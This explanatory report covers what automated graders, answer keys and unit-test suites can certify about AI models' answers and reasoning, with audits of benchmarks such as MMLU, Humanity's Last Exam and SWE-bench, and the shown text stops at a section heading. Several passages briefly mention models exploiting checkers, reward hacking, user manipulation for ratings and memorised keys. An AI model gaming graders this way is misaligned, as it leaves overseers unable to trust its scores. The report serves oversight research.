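# AI Graders and Scalable Oversight: What Automated Evaluation Can Certify About Answers and About Reasoning

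## Answers, reasoning and the task of supervising capable models

Automated evaluation of AI models uses software, or another AI model, to check whether a model's work is correct. Most of it either compares a final answer with a stored reference answer (the answer key) or runs a program against a set of unit tests (the test suite). Developers use the results to compare and train models. Automated evaluation is part of a wider problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other AI systems.

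A student reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in each number. The answer is right, but striking out digits is not a legitimate way to reduce a fraction. A grader who has only the answer key learns that the student wrote 1/4, but not whether the student can reduce fractions. On 16/65, the same method gives 1/5, which is wrong. There are 360 proper fractions of this form, with two-digit numbers, no zeros, and a numerator that ends in the digit the denominator begins with. The method works on only four of them, which MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists as 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

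Seeing the working does not always help either. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) recounts a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in 16/64 in front of a probability class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half.

### What a key can tell apart

In this report, reasoning is valid when every step follows from the premises and earlier steps and no essential step is missing. An answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning valid or invalid, which makes four combinations.

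| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A correct reduction of 16/64. The key passes it. | The cancelled sixes. The key passes it. |
| **Wrong answer** | A correct derivation of 1/4, then a slip that puts 1/5 on the answer line. The key fails it. | The cancelling trick on 16/65. The key fails it. |

An answer key can separate the top row (right answers) from the bottom row (wrong answers), but it cannot separate the columns, which differ in reasoning. The bottom-left cell includes cases where a model reasons its way to the right result and then reports a different one, even though a valid argument from true premises cannot end in a falsehood. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports counts for all four cells, from a hand inspection of 50 responses to commonsense questions by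 GPT-J, a small early language model. In 16 responses the answer and the reasoning were both right, and in 24 both were wrong. Three had a right answer after wrong reasoning, and seven had a wrong answer after right reasoning. A key would pass 19 of these responses and fail 31, without distinguishing the three or the seven from the rest. The inspection was also lenient, counting the reasoning as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the text.

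A false acceptance occurs when a checker passes work that is wrong by the standard it is meant to enforce, and a false rejection occurs when it fails work that is right by that standard. Whether a result counts as either error depends on the choice of standard, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of checker error. Passing the student's 1/4 is no error if the standard is a right final answer, but it is a false acceptance if the standard is valid reasoning, even when the answer key is correct and the checker compares the answer with it correctly.

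### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Outcome supervision rewards or grades only the final result of a piece of work, while process supervision rewards or grades the steps that lead to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

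In the most outcome-based version, the researchers had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right number. In a process-based version, they trained it on complete solutions that people had written. The two models' final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Human annotators then checked the steps in solutions whose final answers were correct, and found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% drops to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. When the researchers added a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) to pick the best of the 96, the rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, so the gap persisted and was larger in proportion.

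In one of the paper's examples of a wrong step behind a right answer, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2, writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubles the 6 to get 12. The paper says this example was chosen because it was bad. The error is mild and lies more in the nonsensical wording than in the arithmetic, but a pupil who needed an explanation would not get one from this response.

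Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with human labels of the individual steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Training against this reward model instead of the answer key cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, so outcome labels can teach a model something about process. The researchers warned against generalising from this result, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, bad conduct may improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

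In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labour. They trained only the models that scored solutions, not the model that wrote them. Their step scorer, known as a process reward model, learned from about 800,000 human labels on single steps and scored each solution by the estimated probability that all its steps were correct. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, its choices had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both a scorer trained on outcomes and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions available. On recent school and competition exams that the models could not have seen, the step scorer reached 72.9% and the outcome-trained scorer 63.8%.

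The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with smaller models. They used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways: with the scorer's verdict on each step, with its verdict on the whole solution, and by checking the final answer. The step labels worked best. The scorer's whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than the answer check, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the answer check giving full marks to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

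This appears to conflict with the DeepMind result, where the two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since in their own data, too, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone, so their 78.2% does not show how many of those solutions were valid throughout. Only the earlier DeepMind study had people assess the reasoning behind the finished models' correct answers.

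### The turn to verifiable rewards

The method that spread after this was a form of outcome supervision, although one might have expected developers to move to process supervision. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. Verifiable rewards are scores that a program computes from an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker (software that mechanically confirms a formal proof), without a learned reward model.

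*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized the approach. For the first model, R1-Zero, the company rewarded correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and the placement of reasoning between designated markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company considered learned reward models, both for outcomes and for steps, but rejected them for reasoning tasks because in large-scale training a model tends to find outputs that score well without being good. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiable rewards now underpin most open reasoning models.

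Later in 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek described two limits of rewarding correct final answers in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). A right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, and a task such as proving a theorem may have no final answer to compare. They report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid. DeepSeek had kept learned judges out of R1's mathematics training, but to address these problems the researchers trained an AI grader, a language model that judges solutions, to find faults in proofs, and used its scores to reward the proof-writing model.

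### Why the difference matters for oversight

If a model correctly answers thousands of new problems, luck cannot be the explanation, and its method works even if the written steps are clumsy. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring the quality of the reasoning, and early evidence supported it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 right answers to grade-school problems and found only one that came from incorrect reasoning, probably because it is hard to reach a free-form number by accident. On harder problems, in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models trained on outcomes got 80.1% of answers right, but human experts accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of cases.

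The argument from track records also holds only for problems like the ones in the record. A student who had met nothing but the four lucky fractions would have a perfect score and a method that fails on the other 356. What an overseer usually wants to know is how a model will behave on the next problem, which may be of a new kind. A valid method carries over to any problem that meets its premises, whereas an invalid one carries over only as far as the coincidence that made it work. (Even a valid written argument is weaker evidence than it seems, since the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.)

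Many important tasks, such as open research problems, have no reference answer, and when the task is to write a proof, the argument is itself the answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that in open-ended scientific work, certifying a proposed answer can be as difficult as producing one. The alternative is to examine the argument. Another AI model is the obvious candidate for this job, but it has trouble judging the argument independently of the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the AI judges it audited mostly went by whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed.

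People rely on work they cannot check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. Such a user lacks the expertise to review a large body of code and may not be able to specify fully what the program should do. Uesato and colleagues had a similar worry when they reported reasoning errors separately from answer errors. Anyone with an answer key can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but reasoning errors in the remaining solutions still reach the user.

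### How much of the accepted work is sound

An overseer who sees a pass wants to know how likely it is that the work is sound. The checker's accuracy does not settle this alone. Let p be the share of sound work among everything submitted, a the rate at which the checker accepts sound work, and b the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of unsound work that it accepts. Sound work that passes then makes up pa of all submissions, and unsound work that passes makes up (1 − p)b, so

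share of accepted work that is sound = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of sound solutions and 20% of unsound ones. A model submits 1,000 solutions, of which 800 are sound. The checker passes 760 of the sound solutions and 40 of the unsound ones, so 95% of what it passes is sound. The same model then moves to harder problems, where only 200 of its 1,000 solutions are sound, while the checker's acceptance rates stay the same. The checker now passes 190 sound solutions and 160 unsound ones, so only 54% of what it passes is sound. If only 20 of the 1,000 solutions are sound, that share falls to 9%.

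Measurements by Xu and colleagues show this happening with real test suites. They ran programs written by a small model, Qwen3-4B, against the public tests of several coding benchmarks and compared the results with the true labels. The tests were about equally strict on two of the benchmarks, accepting 10.8% of the wrong programs on LiveCodeBench and 12.1% on TACO, and they rejected no correct programs on either. Yet 76% of the accepted programs were correct on LiveCodeBench and only 35.5% on TACO. Solving the formula for p shows that roughly a quarter of the programs submitted on LiveCodeBench were correct, against about 6% on TACO, which explains most of the difference.

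The same arithmetic applies when a grader flags a problem instead of passing an answer. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates AI tools that flag fabricated citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. If half were fabricated, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of fabricated and genuine citations can therefore make a checker look far more useful than it will be in practice.

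Rejections have their own version of the formula and can be much more trustworthy than acceptances. Xu and colleagues call a check one-sided when a fail is strong evidence of error but a pass means only that the check found nothing wrong. Software tests are an example, because a program that fails a correct test has a bug, while one that passes may still have a bug that the tests don't cover.

To use the formula, someone has to know a and b, which takes a sample of work whose soundness is already established. Such a sample is hard to get in scalable oversight, almost by definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes scalable oversight as evaluation that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, and notes that the tasks that need it are the ones people struggle to evaluate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable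 Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research agenda around "sandwiching" experiments, which partly address this problem. Non-experts supervise a model on a task that they could not do or judge unaided, and the researchers compare the result with what expert supervision achieves. In that paper's own trial, people who simply questioned a model in conversation produced good, though imperfect, answers to two sets of hard questions. Such an experiment can yield error rates for an oversight method wherever experts exist, but applying those rates to tasks beyond the experts' ability is an extrapolation.

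From here on, to certify means to justify a stated belief at a stated error rate. A pass from LiveCodeBench's public tests justifies the belief that a Qwen3-4B program is correct, with an error rate of 24%. For the same kind of pass on TACO, the error rate is 64.5%, which is too high to justify that belief for most purposes. The answer key that passed the student's 1/4 certifies the value of one fraction, with an error rate that depends on how often answer keys and comparisons are wrong.

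## Checking final answers against a key

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a model's response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form), and passes the response if the answer is equivalent to the key. Someone has to choose the rules for each step, and different rules can give the same model different scores.

### From a response to a verdict

Extracting the final answer is difficult because models write out their working first. Developers usually ask them to put the answer in a marked place, such as a box command in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. A response that puts the right answer elsewhere can be marked wrong. When Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, put the words "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three widely used checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of them. Xin does not count this as a defect, since a checker may never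 have been intended to find an answer inside a sentence, but developers who don't know about this limitation will have correct answers rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points.

Normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that combines it with the other steps. The checker takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with an open-source library called Math-Verify, and passes it if the resulting text is identical to the key. Otherwise, Math-Verify tests whether the two are mathematically equivalent. The developers had to wrap the key in a box command as well, because parsing the bare key could change the expression.

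There are four common ways to test whether an answer is equivalent to the key. Suppose the key is 1/2. String comparison accepts only identical text, so it rejects 0.5 and the unsimplified fraction 2/4. Numerical comparison converts both sides to decimals and accepts any pair that is close enough, so it accepts both answers, but it cannot handle an interval. Symbolic algebra software can check whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, and it can compare intervals if it can parse them. A language model can also compare answers written in ordinary words. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the key (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the equivalent response "all real numbers except -4".

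| Key | Answer | String | Number | Symbolic algebra | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Wrongly fails | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| 1/2 | 2/4 | Wrongly fails | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) | all real numbers except −4 | Wrongly fails | No verdict | Usually cannot parse the words | Usually passes |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Fails | Wrongly passes if the tolerance is 0.01% | Fails | Usually fails |

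The table assumes that 2/4 should pass, but whether it should depends on the question. If the task is to reduce 16/64, a checker that compares only values will pass a student who answers 16/64, because it equals 1/4.

The last row comes from a real fault in one of Xin's checkers, which allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements but not for counts. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found the same problem in a checker for scientific computing tasks. That checker accepted only three invalid outputs in 1,200 test cases, but two of them were circuit values that were one unit off and still within the tolerance.

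### How often answer checkers err

Rule-based checkers, which use only the first three methods, rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample. The researchers ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong open model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 0.99. Recall, the share of right answers that were accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 across the checkers. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

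"Right" here means equivalent to the key. The researchers told GPT-4o that it did not need to answer the question itself, so a precision of 0.99 does not measure whether the keys were correct.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex questions that only those models can solve. This could hide progress. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 76% if the checker's recall were 0.95, but a better model that is right 85% of the time would score only 75% if recall dropped to 0.88.

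A pass from a rule-based answer checker is usually more trustworthy than a fail, the reverse of software tests. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of them were correct. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers from many fields that a Gemini model had judged correct. Even multiple-choice answers caused problems when a response gave the text of an option instead of its letter.

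Many wrong rejections have little to do with mathematics. Xin rewrote 4,990 answer keys without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. For example, it accepted 1/2 but rejected 1/2 followed by a full stop.

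The scores in this range are not quite comparable, because Xin did not score any checker on kinds of rewrite outside its stated scope. The top scorer, a simple text normaliser, was not penalised for rejecting every unsimplified fraction and every rewritten set or interval. If all 31,266 rewrites count for every checker, Xin's figures imply a range of about 42% to 87%. These rates also do not directly measure lost benchmark points, because real responses contain such variants in different proportions.

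Language models can check answers much more accurately. Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each answer and compare it with the key. It agreed with human graders on 98.9% of 800 solutions, accepting one of 275 wrong answers and rejecting eight of 525 right ones. But this result covers only one model, one prompt and one set of problems. Gupta and Joshi cite another language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A model trained against such a checker may also learn to exploit it, and testing the checker on a fixed set of solutions cannot reveal this.

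A common compromise is to consult a language model only when the rules reject an answer. Huang and colleagues added a small reasoning model to a rule-based checker this way, and recall rose by about three points. On the hardest of their four datasets, however, precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from about 1% to nearly 5%.

### Lucky matches and the form of the answer

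A guess can also match the key. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n possible answers on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. The table shows this score for a model that knows 60% of the answers.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Expected score | Share of matches due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| Choice of four | 4 | 70% | 14% |
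| Whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME | 1,000 | 60.04% | 0.07% |
| Open expression | No fixed number | About 60% | Close to zero |

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If a model makes eight independent guesses and one match is enough, it succeeds 90% of the time on a four-way choice and 0.8% of the time on a three-digit answer.

Few guesses are random, though. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, and sometimes it can test each option against the question without solving it. On a problem without answer options, it can work out a few small cases and extrapolate. Luong and colleagues note that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. When they adapted one competition problem, they replaced the variable n with a specific number to make the pattern harder to guess. So a correct three-digit answer is almost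 certainly not a random guess, but it could still be an educated one.

Answer formats that are hard to match by chance also tend to be harder to check. An open expression can be written correctly in many ways, and rule-based checkers miss some of them, whereas a lettered option has only one correct form. Three-digit integers are easy to compare and hard to match by chance, but most questions worth asking don't have a three-digit integer as their answer. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, restricts answers to numbers and objects that symbolic algebra software can represent. Luong and colleagues object that this restriction narrows the range of problems.

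### Errors in the keys

Even a perfect checker will misgrade answers if its key is wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years one of the most widely cited benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was flawed. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several right options, so the share of wrong keys is lower. In virology, 57% of the questions were flawed and 33% had a wrong key. The key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

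Two audits of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, inspected questions where a model's answer disagreed with the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 300 problems and inspected by hand every one that at least one leading model had missed. They list one wrong key and 26 badly written questions, or 9% in total, though their introduction puts the error rate at 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the keys for 1,000 problems with answers from OpenAI's o3 and found 11 wrong keys and nine ambiguous questions. Both audits put wrong keys at around 1% or less, and they differ mainly in what they count as a bad question. Both can miss flaws, since a model may interpret an ambiguous question as its author did. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had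 missed.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, has far more errors. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for literature research, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the keys and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the error rate at 18% after its own checks.

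Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so the repaired and unsettled questions, about three-quarters of the exam, did not all have wrong keys. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had a wrong answer.

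The way the makers of Humanity's Last Exam selected questions probably contributed to its wrong answer keys. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The makers also wanted questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a wrong key makes any question look hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models fail all 50 of these and 190 of the other 950. Keeping only the questions they failed raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

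Auditors of hard benchmarks increasingly rely on AI models, but disagreement with the key by a majority of models is weak evidence by itself that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same non-key answer. A GPT-5.4 checker with access to authoritative sources found the key wrong in 23.8% of the cases it examined and correct in 65.4%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical questions, including 94 that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight agreed on another answer. It faulted the key in 59 of those 94 (63%), and a second reviewer instructed to defend the key agreed. These faults include outdated and ambiguous keys, and no clinician had confirmed them.

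Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give more weight to which models disagree. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones, while on a question with a wrong key they match it less often. The researchers describe each question with a curve from educational testing:

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

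Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the probability is near c, roughly chance, for very weak models and near d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. Their data covered 114 models and seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, drawing on the opinions of several strong models, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions. The method cannot catch an error that the strong models share with the key. Land and Bikel also traced errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks whose makers had copied the keys.

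### What wrong keys do to scores

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, q the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and m the share of wrong keys that it matches. The model's score is (1 − e)q + em. A model that knows every answer has q = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. A score above that suggests that the model has seen the keys. In the virology part of MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 60% of all keys but 91% of the keys to questions without errors. When Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43%.

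Correcting an answer key can change how models rank, but sometimes it barely does. When *From Small to Large* removed the 125 medical questions with faulty keys, every model gained two to three points, and the only change in ranking was between two models that had been tied. On MMLU's virology questions, however, corrections moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to a tie for first.

Wrong keys can also hide real failures. Once scores on an old benchmark level off at 90% to 95%, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the keys and move on. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples of fifteen such benchmarks, and on most of them no model they tested got everything right.

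A model that has memorised an answer key also gets credit where the key is wrong. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the key on flawed questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often, which they see as possible evidence of memorisation. Land and Bikel detected wrong labels in tests of preference between responses. One reward model agreed with 78% of those labels, while comparable models agreed with 38%. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them, but the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

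### What a match establishes

If the checker compares them correctly, a match shows that an answer agrees with the key. It shows that the answer is correct only if the key is correct. When some keys may be wrong, how far a match can be trusted also depends on whether the model could have seen them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly, whether the key is right or wrong. Suppose it also matches 10 of the wrong keys by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. It passes on 730 questions, and 720 of those answers (98.6%) are correct. Its fails are much less reliable, because 180 of the 270 are correct answers to questions with wrong keys. A second model does equally well on the 800 questions with correct keys but has memorised all 200 wrong keys. It passes on 920 questions, and only 78% of those answers are correct. It scores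 92% and the first model scores 73%, although the second model gives 180 fewer correct answers.

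## Unit tests as the standard for code

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite serves as the answer key for code, but it leaves more unchecked than a key does in mathematics, where there is only a final answer to compare. A program must also work on inputs that the tests don't include.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

Many coding benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue (a bug report or a request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The AI model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The developers' patch serves as the reference.

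The research group Epoch AI explains that two sets of tests determine the grade. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, so they catch patches that break something else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

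The first condition matters because a test that passes on the unfixed code can't show that the fix works. Such tests are common outside benchmarks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at repairs of slow code that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the repair also passed on the unrepaired code.

Even a proper fail-to-pass test only distinguishes the old code from the reference version. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it meets the requirement wherever the program is meant to work. How strongly plausibility supports correctness depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the software that runs them works properly. A test can also run a line of code without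 checking the result, so a suite that runs every line may still miss errors.

### Passing a sample of inputs

Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a fraction f of its possible inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The program passes every test with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing 20 random tests. The tester needs 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

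| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Passing 20 tests shows only that a program is wrong on at most about 14% of inputs, at 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the tester draws the inputs at random and independently of the program. Developers pick their test cases by hand, and a typical suite contains the cases that came to mind. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. An issue asked for a change in how Django hands a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, and 25 patches from AI agents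 passed it without doing the conversion. A thousand more text passwords would not have exposed them, but a single numeric password would. (The issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue about whether handling them was part of the task.)

Hand-picked tests can be far stronger than random ones if the tester guesses where the errors are. But they lose their value if the program's writer can guess the tests, and a model trained on thousands of similar suites is well placed to do so. A program that is right only on the predictable cases will always pass a suite made up of them, however many it contains.

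### Tests that reject correct work

The original SWE-bench had many unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 of its problems. Three engineers reviewed each one. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which developers then used for two years to compare models.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they found. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable solver. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. The tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the issue,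 so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One reference patch for the algebra library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

Wu and colleagues caution that the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model had trouble with. Still, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, since the 82 flawed problems make up that share even if the other 362 are perfect. A model that solved every fair problem and no flawed one would therefore score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

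Models can pass flawed problems, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the projects' later code or documentation in training. Passing such a problem is evidence of exposure, much as matching a wrong answer key would be.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each task includes written requirements as well as the issue. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

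An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents with access to the code investigate each flagged task several times by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task, at first without seeing the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

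There were four kinds of flaws. The first two examples in the table are the pylint and SymPy problems, and the last two come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later repair of the benchmark.

| Flaw | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never gives | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified description | The tests cover three bugs, the description one | Correct patches fail |
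| Misleading description | The description specifies one type of input, and the test supplies another | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only how a new cache handles errors | Incomplete patches pass |

The engineers and the agents disagreed about the kinds of flaws as well as their number. Their labels overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This is the only one of the four flaws that inflates scores, and it is harder to notice because it doesn't cause attempts to fail. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both totals may be too low.

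By then, a failure on SWE-Bench Pro had become hard to interpret, because a pass rate of 80.3% leaves about 144 failed tasks, fewer than the 200 that the agents judged broken.

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired the benchmark that autumn. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original 731. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 tasks the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to stop unrelated tests from running. The most common flaw in the tasks themselves, found in 141 cases, was a requirement that was tested but missing from the instructions. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". None of the systems tested on the old version had solved the task, but after the instructions were changed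 to mention the shorter form, all five systems that tried it solved it.

The team employed 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours. To check that a rewritten instruction was sufficient, a second engineer wrote a solution from it without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, passed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

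### Tests that accept wrong work

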